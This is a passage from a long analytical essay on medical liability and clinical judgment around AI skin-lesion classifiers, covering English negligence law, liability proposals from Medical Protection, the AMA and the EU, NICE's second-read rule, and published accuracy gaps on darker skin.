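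*Bolam* alone gives a doctor plenty of room to override a tool. If some responsible dermatologists would biopsy a lesion that the tool cleared and others would leave it alone, both courses are acceptable. *Bolitho*, however, could support deference to the tool. Once a tool has a strong enough record, a court might decide that doctors who routinely ignore it have no logical basis for doing so, however many of them there are.

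The same test can count against relying on a tool. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that courts have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology. She cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), where a small chance of serious harm made the decision not to refer a patient logically indefensible. A possible melanoma on the sole also carries a small chance of serious harm, and a court could reason the same way about a doctor who accepted a "low risk" result and did not refer the patient.

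Courts also rely on clinical guidelines, including those of NICE. A doctor who follows one usually has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, but if she departs from it without an explanation, the court may infer that she was negligent. Berz's argument about AI largely extends this treatment to tools that a body such as NICE has endorsed.

### Does being more accurate create a duty?

The most direct legal argument for deference is that a tool's accuracy can create a duty to use it. Berz quotes Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's prediction in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law "will require" its use in some areas of diagnosis. But their subtitle warns of "tort-induced over-reliance" on machine learning, meaning that fear of lawsuits could push doctors to rely too heavily on machines.

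A doctor could fulfil a duty to use a tool by running it and then disagreeing with its answer. But if the law requires the tool because its answers are better than doctors' own, a doctor who ignores the answer gives the patient none of that benefit. She would have to explain why she disagreed, and her own contrary judgment would be a weak reason if the tool is more accurate than she is.

Berz, who writes about English law, rejects the view that doctors have a duty to follow a tool because it is accurate. She argues first that doctors often cannot tell how likely a tool is to be wrong in their own clinics. A developer's test results may not hold for other patients, and European and British certification marks do not give doctors the kind of assurance that drug approval does. She cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

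Berz's second argument is that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. To show that a doctor was negligent in not deferring to the tool, a claimant would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for the particular case, patient and doctor. She thinks claimants will rarely be able to do so.

The first argument is strong, though better testing could answer it. The second is weaker than it looks, because any doctor can say that she may be better than average, and few have measured their own accuracy. In Melton's study, 11 of the 14 counsellors would have been wrong to make that claim. If a court accepted it without evidence, even an excellent tool would never create an expectation that doctors follow it.

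Berz also draws on the reluctance of English courts to treat population statistics as proof of what happened to one person. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd*, a court considered whether a claimant had to show that an oral contraceptive doubled the risk of cardiovascular injury to prove that it had caused hers. But that case concerned causation. Whether a doctor acted reasonably depends on what she should have done before anyone knew the outcome, when probabilities are often her best guide. Berz accepts that a tool's statistical performance bears on the size of the risk, as one consideration among several.

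### When an expectation to follow does arise

Berz proposes replacing a duty based on accuracy with a requirement that doctors explain why they didn't follow a tool only when several conditions are all met.

A doctor can have a duty to follow a tool's recommendation only if her use of the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient. She has no such duty if the device lacks approval or if she would be using it outside its intended scope.

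A body with the right expertise must also have endorsed the tool. Regulatory clearance allows a doctor to use a tool but does not oblige her to rely on it. An endorsement from NICE goes further, because NICE looks at whether a technology works in practice and is worth its cost. Under *Bolam*, the endorsement is evidence that responsible doctors consider it proper to rely on the tool. Berz adds that doctors need to know in advance what the tool is for, where its training data came from and where it performs poorly.

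The last condition is that the doctor can see, in clinical terms, why the tool made its recommendation for a particular patient, though she does not need to understand the whole program. Berz suggests that a tool could show the features behind its estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient lies outside the range of the training data, rather than only "malignancy risk: 0.72".

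When these conditions hold and the tool makes a confident recommendation that fits prevailing standards, Berz expects a reasonable doctor at least to engage with it. Departing from the recommendation is not negligent in itself, but it calls for a clinically reasoned explanation. If a tool later becomes part of ordinary practice, a doctor would justify departing from it by citing something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the tool.

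Few current skin tools would meet the last condition. A device that returns only "low risk" gives the physician nothing to interpret, so on Berz's account she has no duty to comply with it. Someone persuaded by Meehl would find this odd, because a formula's accuracy does not depend on whether its user understands the result.

Blackman and Veerapen also doubt that doctors need an explanation for each result. They reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They compare an unexplained AI output with a clinical guideline. Around half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient. Explanations may not help doctors catch errors, since research the two cite found that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

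Supporters of this view think doctors should look at how a tool was developed and tested. A physician can compare her patient's demographic details with those of the people in the training data, even if the tool doesn't explain its result. For a patient with type VI skin, this seems more useful than checking a heat map. A heat map might show that the network had responded to a ruler beside the lesion, which would be an excellent reason to ignore the result. But a heat map centred on the lesion would not show how often the tool misses melanoma on very dark skin.

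### Which explanations count

Berz lists the explanations a doctor could give for not using an endorsed tool. One is that the tool was unavailable. The others are more relevant to overrides, and the right-hand column below shows how each might apply to a skin-lesion tool.

| Explanation | Berz's position | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's case is materially outside what the tool was designed for | Accepts | The patch is on the sole and the label excludes soles |
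| There is evidence of systematic bias in the training data | Accepts | The developer's own records show almost no images of dark skin |
| There is a demonstrated mismatch with the clinician's patients | Accepts | An audit finds that the tool misses more cancers among the clinic's dark-skinned patients |
| The patient has given an informed refusal | Accepts | The patient understands what the tool does and does not want it used |
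| The clinician feels uneasy | Rejects | "I don't trust computers with skin" |
| The clinician has had anecdotal bad experiences | Rejects | A colleague once saw the tool miss a melanoma |

She wrote this list for doctors who decline to use a tool. Most of it also applies to doctors who have seen the result and disagree, but they can also point to a fact about the patient that conflicts with the result. The changing patch is such a fact, and it is the closest thing in the running case to Meehl's broken leg.

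The distinction between anecdote and evidence is sensible but not always sharp. One missed melanoma is weak evidence about a tool that assesses thousands of lesions. Five missed melanomas in dark-skinned patients at one clinic might be much stronger evidence, depending on how many the tool caught. A doctor who records both the catches and the misses can begin to estimate how often the tool fails in these patients, which is not possible from remembered misses alone.

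The case is harder when there is no evidence either way, as when a developer has never published accuracy figures for type VI skin. The list seems to leave the physician without an acceptable reason to override the tool, because an untested tool has not been shown to be biased. But Berz writes elsewhere that relying on a tool could be negligent if nobody had validated its performance for certain groups, such as racial minorities. A doctor can hardly be required to follow the tool's recommendation in that situation.

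The answer depends on who has to show what. If poor fit is an excuse for departing from the tool, the physician must produce evidence of it. If good fit is a condition of the expectation, somebody else must first show that the tool suits patients like hers. Berz puts fit in both places. The second reading seems better, because she also makes advance disclosure of a tool's limits a condition, and a developer that has never measured accuracy on dark skin cannot disclose it. (She sets a higher bar for a duty to tell the patient, which needs a known deficit.)

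### The deference view and the running case

The strongest objection to deference is that a tool can be more accurate than doctors overall but less accurate for some groups of patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cancers, 900 are in patients with lighter skin and 100 are in patients with darker skin. The tool catches 95% of the cancers in the first group and 60% in the second, while doctors catch 85% and 75%. Overall, the tool catches 915 cancers and doctors catch 840. A study that reported only these totals would support using the tool for everyone, even though patients with darker skin would be worse off with it.

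Berz makes the same objection in moral terms. If courts looked only at overall accuracy, they could endorse a practice that helps most people but disproportionately misses diagnoses in patients from racial minorities or with rare conditions.

Supporters of deference can accept all of this, because a tool's poor performance on skin like this patient's is a specific reason not to follow it. They would therefore permit the override but ask the physician for some evidence that the problem is real. They can also point out that lower accuracy on dark skin is not quite enough by itself. If the doctors in the example caught only 50% of cancers in darker skin, the tool would still do better than the doctors for those patients, even with its much lower score.

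Meehl's studies compared clinical and statistical predictions of the same outcome, so they count less against a physician who biopsies a lesion that the tool classified as benign. She is ordering a better test rather than replacing the tool's opinion with her own, and the pathologist's answer will usually be more reliable than either her reading or the tool's. One can still argue on statistical grounds that too many of these biopsies would do more harm than good. The statistical argument applies fully to a physician who decides that a flagged lesion is harmless and sends the patient home.

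For the patch on the sole, the deference view leads to the same answer as the view that the physician's judgment decides. The patch has changed, which the photograph could not show. If the tool's label excludes soles, the patient is also outside its intended use, and there is nothing to defer to. Even if the label includes them, "low risk" conflicts with ordinary care for a changing dark patch on the sole, and Berz expects deference only to recommendations that fit prevailing standards. For serious disagreements in fields such as cancer care, she suggests automatically sending the case for human review, in this case by a dermatologist.

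The two views can lead to different decisions about a small, stable mole on the forearm of a patient with type VI skin. A physician who relies on her own judgment might biopsy it because she does not trust the tool on dark skin. Under the deference view, she would need firmer grounds, such as published figures showing that the tool misses more cancers on such skin, a record of its training images, or official guidance recommending a human check. For DERM, NICE's request for a second read of results on black and brown skin would be sufficient, because NICE endorsed the tool and limited that endorsement itself.

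For many other products she will find nothing similar. She can take a history and read a label, but she cannot measure a tool's accuracy on type VI skin, because one family practice sees far too few melanomas in such patients. The developer or a hospital that pools results from many clinics is much better placed to collect that data.

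## The view that hospitals and developers should decide for whom a tool is reliable

On the third view, the organisations that build, approve and buy a tool are responsible for its reliability. They should find out for which patients it fails and either tell the doctors who use it or stop it from giving results for those patients. A physician who treats one patient at a time cannot audit a model, and on this view nobody should expect her to.

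Pooling cases across hospitals gives a more precise estimate of a tool's reliability than a clinic can get from a few cases of its own. Suppose a clinic has run a tool on ten melanomas in patients with type VI skin, and the tool flagged eight. Its true sensitivity for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the tool could be very poor or excellent. If a group of hospitals pooled 200 such melanomas and the tool flagged 160, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

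The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, argues in *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) that individual users often cannot discern the limitations or biases behind an AI output. It therefore wants national guidelines to place responsibility for AI errors on the healthcare organisation that adopts the system, possibly together with the developer. It also wants doctors to keep the right to disagree with the system "without additional repercussions", and to remain responsible for the final decision. CPME does not explain who is responsible when a doctor accepts a tool's wrong result and misses a melanoma.

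Organisations can check a tool against pooled patient records, which a doctor on a ward cannot do, but they do not always use this advantage. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An external study found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, but many hospitals had already put it to use.

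### Blame without control

Medical Protection, a member-owned organisation that defends doctors against claims, thinks the law now blames clinicians for things they cannot control. According to its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a clinician who rejects an appropriate AI output may face an allegation of negligence if the patient does badly. If she follows a bad recommendation, she may become the "liability sink", the person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely understands.

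The paper illustrates the second half of the dilemma with two invented cases. In one, a family doctor follows an AI system's advice to raise a woman's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and she bleeds so badly that she needs surgery. In the other, software screens a chest X-ray and highlights nothing, which reassures the radiologist, who reports no significant abnormality. Six months later, the patient has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share the liability in both cases.

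British law makes that difficult. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a maker is strictly liable for a defective product, so an injured person must prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness. The Act mainly covers physical goods. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) cites a legal taskforce's view that it would cover AI built into a smart fridge but not standalone AI. By that reasoning, an injured patient might have a claim under the Act against the maker of a handheld device such as DermaSensor, but not against the maker of a photograph app.

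Medical Protection wants Parliament to apply strict liability to AI systems, following the model of a revised EU directive that member states must adopt by December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, stops companies from excluding their liability by contract, and lets courts presume a defect that is probable but excessively difficult to prove. The same rules are expected to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, but not in the rest of the United Kingdom.

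Medical Protection's members would gain from the change. The bind is also probably less severe than the paper suggests. In Price and colleagues' grid, which describes American law, a physician who gives standard care is not liable, whatever the AI advised. The radiologist in the invented case also erred, because a later review of the X-ray found an abnormality that should have prompted further investigation. Strict liability would give the patient someone else to sue, but Medical Protection accepts that the radiologist would still be liable.

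The reform might give the physician in the running case more information about the tool, because a developer that has to pay for undisclosed failures has a reason to measure accuracy on dark skin and publish the result. She would still have to decide whether to take a biopsy.

Phillips, writing for a law firm, is wary of blaming only the manufacturer. Negligence law can also apply to a hospital that deployed a tool carelessly, and she thinks somebody in its procurement team surely owes patients and doctors a duty to assess the tool and keep monitoring it. But courts have not yet applied negligence law to medical AI, so no hospital knows what standard it has to meet. Professional bodies could help set one through their guidance.

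Medical Protection also supported a 2025 white paper proposing that, until the law changes, tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations. A skin tool might then display similar past lesions and their diagnoses without labelling the patient's lesion "low risk". The physician would have nothing to override, but a page of harmless-looking moles might influence her as much as the label would.

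### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a liability framework in late October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which make the customer cover the cost of claims. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

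In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Under its proposal, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result. Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice* records an earlier AMA principle that whoever mandates the use of AI must bear all the applicable liability, and that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis.

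Contracts can undo this division of responsibility. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Medical Protection about Irish contracts. A developer that can write such a clause has less reason to find out where its tool fails.

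The AMA's policy also seems to address overriding directly. NewsBreak's two-sentence article *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek protection for physicians who decline to use a tool or to follow its recommendation. Bettelheim's longer article does not mention this part of the policy.

The effect of such a protection would depend on how a legislature wrote it. A narrow law could prevent a patient's lawyer from treating the disagreement itself as negligence, while the court would still decide whether the physician gave competent care. That would be enough to protect a physician who biopsies the patch on the sole. A broad law could protect her from any claim that arose from ignoring the tool. A doctor who dismissed a correct warning because the clinic was running late might then owe the patient nothing. Under the FSMB report, that doctor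 would at least be asked for a reason. The narrow law seems much better because it would let physicians disagree with the tool without excusing careless medicine.

A separate AMA framework, released on 13 October, covers agentic AI, systems that carry out clinical tasks with some independence. Under the framework, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, clinicians should identify the patients a system is for and evaluate how well it fits that population. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

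This test divides responsibility sensibly for an advisory skin tool. The developer knows which images it trained the tool on, so it should answer for an undisclosed weakness on dark skin. The hospital can check whether its patients resemble the people in the developer's studies. The physician, who knows that the patch has changed, should answer for ignoring that. But the framework is voluntary, and KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that it sets no requirements for physicians or developers.

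### Rules about what clinicians must know

A few binding rules affect what a physician can learn about a tool. In the United States, a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

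It is unclear how the duty to identify tools applies to a skin-lesion classifier. If a kidney-test formula adjusts for race, a hospital can see race among its inputs. A lesion classifier receives a photograph that shows skin colour, but nobody enters skin colour as a variable. The general ban on discrimination covers both tools, but a hospital that searched only for explicit variables would miss the classifier.

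The AMA objected that the rule puts duties on the wrong people. Ehrenfeld, then the association's immediate past president, complained in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that physicians could face penalties for relying on a discriminatory tool while no law required its developer to be transparent about it. He advised physicians that using tools without such information would probably increase their risk of liability. His complaint is fair for individual physicians, but a large hospital, which the rule also covers, can refuse to buy a tool until the developer provides its figures for each skin type.

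Another federal rule does require some disclosure. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic health record software has had to show users certain facts about the predictive tools its vendor supplies, including the intended patients, the uses the developer warns against, and how the developer tested the tool for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the office that runs the certification programme proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. Even the full rule would do little to help the physician in the running case if her clinic bought its skin tool separately from its record system.

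The EU's AI Act requires more. Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions that state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the developer must help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires hospitals and other users to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

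A European physician may have to wait for this information. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Tools that count as high-risk because they are medical devices should fall under the later date. Developers could also argue that the words "where appropriate" mean they need not publish figures for each skin type.

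Article 14 guarantees that a clinician can override a system but does not specify when she should. A new California law has a similar gap. The law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools, KFF reports. A hospital could not order its doctors to follow a skin-lesion tool under such a law, but a doctor would still need to judge whether she had a good reason to override it.

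### NICE's rule for black and brown skin

In its 2025 guidance on AI for skin lesions, NICE goes further than disclosure by telling clinics what to do about a possible weakness. It asked for a second read of DERM's proposed discharges of patients with black or brown skin because it had little evidence about the tool's accuracy in these patients, without waiting for proof that the tool was worse for them.

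Under a rule like this, a second reading doesn't depend on anyone having a reason to doubt the tool. The first two views could lead to different decisions about the small, stable forearm mole on a patient with type VI skin. Without a rule, the physician must think of the problem herself, decide whether her doubt is strong enough, and defend the decision in her notes. NICE's rule requires a second reader to examine the mole for every such patient, including those whose doctor was tired or had never heard of the problem.

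The second reads would add a modest burden. By NHS England's estimate, DERM might propose to discharge 300 of every 1,000 referrals. If one patient in ten has black or brown skin, about 30 of those discharges would need a second read. If readers reversed 40 to 50% of them, as they did at the two NHS trusts that NICE describes, 12 to 15 patients would stay in the queue for a dermatologist, most of them probably with harmless lesions. Only patients with darker skin would face these extra waits and biopsies.

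NICE's rule guarantees that a human makes the decision, but the second reader still has to decide whether to accept the tool's answer. But NICE considers AI assessment unsuitable for lesions on the palms and soles, so a clinic that followed the guidance would never run the tool on the patch in the running case. The physician would see no "low risk" result, and she would biopsy or refer a changing patch on the sole as she would have before AI existed.

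A hospital could go further and switch a tool off for everyone with dark skin. This is the safest choice if the tool is much worse than the doctors, but it denies those patients the tool's benefits and produces no evidence that could improve it, the feedback loop the American College of Physicians warns about. It could also raise a question under the US non-discrimination rule, since the hospital would be withholding a service because of colour. Running the tool with a human check avoids most of these problems.

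### Coarse rules and the exceptions to them

Opponents of this view point out that a rule sorts patients by one or two features and will misclassify some of them. NICE's category of "black or brown skin" depends on judgment, so two nurses could disagree about a patient of South Asian descent with fairly light skin, and whether she gets a second read would depend on which nurse took the photograph. A white patient whose melanoma has no pigment gets no second read, although the tool may be just as unreliable for him.

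The physician remains responsible for these exceptions, as NICE tells professionals. A rule may also leave her worse off than having none. If official guidance approves a tool for patients with lighter skin, a doctor who overrides the tool for one of them departs from both the guidance and the software, and a court may expect a better explanation.

Supporters reply that a rule leaves the physician fewer exceptions to handle, and that most of these depend on facts about the patient, such as a changing lesion, which she is well placed to notice. A hospital can also learn from these exceptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* recommends that health systems test tools on their own patients, log overrides with a brief reason, and record the software version used and its output. If doctors kept overriding a tool for patients with light brown skin and the biopsies often proved them right,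 the hospital could extend the second read to those patients.

The reply is stronger if the rule can only add caution. A hospital can require a human check for some patients and leave every doctor free to order a biopsy for anyone else. Then, even if the hospital chooses the wrong patients for the check, the rule never prevents a biopsy that a doctor thinks necessary. It doesn't stop doctors from dismissing warnings, so a hospital might reasonably require a second opinion when they do.

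But someone has to measure how reliable a tool is, and each party would prefer that another do it. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals have difficulty identifying flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. In a small practice, the physician may have chosen and bought the tool herself, so there is no hospital to write a rule. If the developer has also published nothing about dark skin, she still has to judge for herself whether the tool is reliable for those patients.

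### Where the three views part

All three views would allow a biopsy of the changing patch on the sole. Their disagreements matter for less obvious lesions, and depend partly on the size of the accuracy gap. If a tool misses only slightly more cancers on type VI skin than on type II, a special rule for dark skin would mostly produce extra biopsies, and a doctor's doubts about the tool's accuracy on dark skin would deserve little weight. If it misses several times as many, even a firm supporter of deference to the tool would want a human check.

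The views also assume different things about doctors. The first assumes that a physician can recognise when the tool is wrong, and the second that she will reverse too many correct answers. The third is meant to make her skill at spotting the tool's errors matter less, but NICE's second readers still have to accept or reject its answer, and a second read does little good if they cannot tell a missed cancer from a harmless mole.

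Even an exact figure for type VI skin would describe a group, so people could still disagree about whether it justifies overriding the tool for one patient whose lesion looks harmless. They also disagree about what a written reason achieves. FSMB treats it as the physician's defence of her decision, while Becker's Hospital Review treats it as data from which a hospital can learn. A note written mainly to protect the doctor may leave out the uncertainty the hospital most needs to know about.

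## How accurate skin-lesion tools are on darker skin

Several image classifiers from around 2020 missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. Since then, some developers have narrowed the gap in their own tests, and one group reports reversing it. The published figures for the products doctors use today are based on too few cancers in dark-skinned patients to show whether a gap exists.

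A doctor reading such figures needs to know whether a tool is known to perform worse on dark skin, has been shown to perform similarly, or has not been properly tested on it. "No evidence of a difference" can describe a study that compared hundreds of cancers and found similar results, or one with a dozen cancers that could easily have missed a large difference.

### Why accuracy can fall

The simplest cause is a shortage of images. If only one training image in a hundred shows dark skin, mistakes on those images add little to the network's total error, so training does little to correct them. The same shortage in the test set hides the problem. In *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology*, Daneshjou, Kovarik and Ko (2021) examined a system that Liu and colleagues built to distinguish 26 skin conditions. Less than 3% of the cases in its validation data had type V skin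 and only one case had type VI, so Liu's team could not have noticed if the system failed on type VI skin.

DermaSensor's training data also included few people with darker skin. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives a skin type for 700 people in the training set, and only 11 of them had type V or VI. The company then tuned the algorithm on a second set, in which 70 of 435 people had those skin types.

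The colour of the surrounding skin can also mislead a network. Melanoma is much more common in light-skinned people, so most photographs of it show light skin around the lesion. A network that learns to associate light skin with melanoma would give lesions on dark skin a lower risk score, whatever they looked like.

Attia and Mukherjee tried to remove this cue by repainting the skin around each training lesion in various tones, leaving the lesion itself unchanged. Repainting cut errors caused by the background by a factor of nearly four without reducing accuracy. But their test on real dark skin used only 100 images, 50 of them melanomas. If a model caught 40 of those 50, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. The lesions in the repainted images also still come mostly from light-skinned patients, so the network cannot learn from them how disease looks on dark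 skin.

On Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, inflammation often appears purple, brown or grey instead of red, so a model that has learned to detect inflammation by its redness may miss it. A dark lesion presumably also stands out less against dark skin, which would make its edges harder to find.

The site of the lesion adds to the problem because Black and Asian patients have a larger share of their lesions on the palms and soles, where the skin is thick and ridged and pigment forms different patterns. DermaSensor's developers excluded these sites from their main trial, and only 7 of the trial's 1,579 lesions were anywhere on the foot. A tool could be equally accurate on arm moles in all patients and still be untested on the lesions that matter most for many people with dark skin.

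Finally, the labels may be wrong. Liu's team mostly used diagnoses that dermatologists had agreed on from photographs. In the data they used to compare the system with clinicians, biopsy had confirmed only 52 cancers, six of them melanomas. If doctors miss cancer more often on dark skin, more of those cancers will be labelled harmless in the training set, and the network will learn to repeat the mistake. If the test set is labelled the same way, the repeated mistake will be scored as correct. Biopsy results avoid this problem, but they exist only for lesions a doctor already found suspicious.

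### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

The best-known test of these tools on darker skin is *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), by a group at Stanford. They searched their clinics' records from 2010 to 2020 for biopsied lesions in patients who described themselves as Black. They matched each lesion on type V or VI skin with one on type I or II skin, with the same diagnosis where they could, from a patient of the same gender and similar age. Without this matching, a difference in accuracy might only have reflected different diseases in the two groups.

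The preprint describes 440 images of 390 patients. Of these, 208 showed light skin, including 49 with cancers, and 207 showed dark skin, including 48 with cancers. The other 25 showed Fitzpatrick skin types III and IV. Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis. The full public set, Diverse Dermatology Images, now has 656 images.

The group tested three models. ModelDerm was available online, and its developers had trained it on images of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm followed the design of a well-known 2017 Stanford system. HAM 10000 had the same design as DeepDerm but was trained only on the Austrian and Australian close-up images described earlier.

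The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off score for flagging a lesion, so it measures how well a model ranks lesions but not how many cancers it will flag in practice.

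| Model | AUC on its original test | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, types I–II | Sensitivity, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% over all skin types | 4% over all skin types |

DeepDerm detected about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin, where it ranked lesions no better than random guessing. A difference in sensitivity that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and ModelDerm's difference was also statistically significant. The differences in AUC are less certain, because each model's margins of error for light and dark skin overlap.

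Skin colour explains only part of the models' poor results. Over the whole set, their AUCs were 29 to 40% lower than on their original tests, and most of that drop occurred on light skin too. ModelDerm's AUC fell by about 0.3 on light skin and by a further 0.09 on dark skin. These lesions were hard for any model because a doctor had judged every one worth a biopsy, some were rare diseases, and the clinics had typically photographed them with a phone from about six inches away. HAM 10000's training data included no ordinary photographs.

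When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, the AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm, which scored 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. Its sensitivity was still lower on dark skin, at 28% against 41%, but chance could explain that difference. DeepDerm still did worse on dark skin, catching 31% of cancers against 71% on light skin. ModelDerm's more varied training data may explain its smaller gap, but one model is weak evidence.

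HAM 10000 had the highest AUC of the three models but detected almost no cancers. The group had set the model's cut-off on the original close-up images, and at that setting it classified nearly every lesion in the new photographs as benign. A similar problem could arise on dark skin if a tool ranks lesions well there but gives them all slightly lower scores than on light skin, because it would then miss more cancers at the same cut-off.

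The researchers also tried to fix DeepDerm with three training methods meant to make a model perform evenly across groups. None of them closed the gap. The best method gave an AUC of 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as DeepDerm's original results. The test was somewhat imperfect because these methods require a group label for each image, and the training images had no skin-type labels. The researchers used the hospital or archive that supplied each image as a rough substitute.

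In the version of the study published in *Science Advances* in 2022, the group reported that further training on the Diverse Dermatology Images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, which the new methods had failed to do. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can fix the problem if they collect the right images. But the set contains only a few hundred photographs from one university's clinics, so a repaired model would still need testing on patients from elsewhere.

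These results describe models from 2021 or earlier. The evidence indicates that DeepDerm performed worse on dark skin, but applying the same figures to a different product in a clinic today would be a mistake.

### Newer models

Many newer systems are language models that take a photograph and write a diagnosis. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates the patient's skin tone and uses it to help choose which of eight small sub-networks process the image. The model's training data included 8,220 images from a collection devoted to disease on black skin.

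The developers tested SkinGPT-R1 on 3,333 photographs of ten common groups of skin disease. It gave the correct diagnosis for 55.0% of images of type V skin and 54.9% of type VI. Its worst result was 41.4% on type I, the lightest skin. When the developers removed the sub-networks, accuracy fell most on types V and VI, so the sub-networks seem to have helped on darker skin.

The other models in the comparison did worse on dark skin. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, scored 30.9% on type V and 28.1% on type VI, its lowest score for any skin type. GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI that newer models have since surpassed, scored 30.6% and 26.0%. These scores are weak evidence of how the latest general-purpose models perform.

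The accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin disappeared in SkinGPT-R1's results, but the model's own developers reported them. The photographs came from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection whose cancer diagnoses are not confirmed by biopsy, as Daneshjou and colleagues had pointed out. Naming a common skin disease is also a different task from detecting melanoma, so a doctor cannot infer the model's sensitivity for cancer from these percentages.

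Shen and colleagues also ran their model on all 656 of the Diverse Dermatology Images. It was right 7.1% of the time in the skin-type group where it did worst. They describe this as a five-fold improvement over another model, LLaVA-Med, which was right 1.4% of the time on skin types V and VI. A model with accuracy this low is of no use to a doctor, even if it is much fairer than its competitors.

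Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology*, also found a moderate gap in an earlier model, SkinGPT-4. Dermatologists graded its answers on 300 cases of eczema, psoriasis and other non-cancerous conditions, and its diagnostic accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the lightest and darkest skin. The model invented details about objects or anatomy in about 18% of cases.

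Nijjer and colleagues then retrained the model and called the new version fair, but they report the largest difference between skin tones as 0.21 in the abstract and 0.50 in the results section. Because of this conflict, the paper is not good evidence that retraining solved the problem for this model.

### What a dozen cancers can show

Suppose a tool catches 11 of 12 cancers in patients with dark skin. Its measured sensitivity is 92%, but one more miss would have lowered that to 83%. The 95% interval, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. A tool with a true sensitivity of only 70% would still catch at least 11 of 12 cancers in about one of every 12 such tests.

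In DermaSensor's main trial, the device flagged 10 of 12 melanomas and severely atypical moles in patients with skin types IV to VI, or 83% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 98%). In types I to III, it flagged 32 of 36, or 89%. These figures are consistent with either no gap between the groups or a very large one.

| Skin type | Participants in the trial | Melanomas and severely atypical moles | Flagged by the device |
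|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| II | 278 | 12 | 11 |
| III | 352 | 14 | 11 |
| IV | 148 | 5 | 4 |
| V | 110 | 6 | 5 |
| VI | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The summary reports the device's sensitivity for skin type VI as 100%, based on one lesion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the figure provides almost no information.

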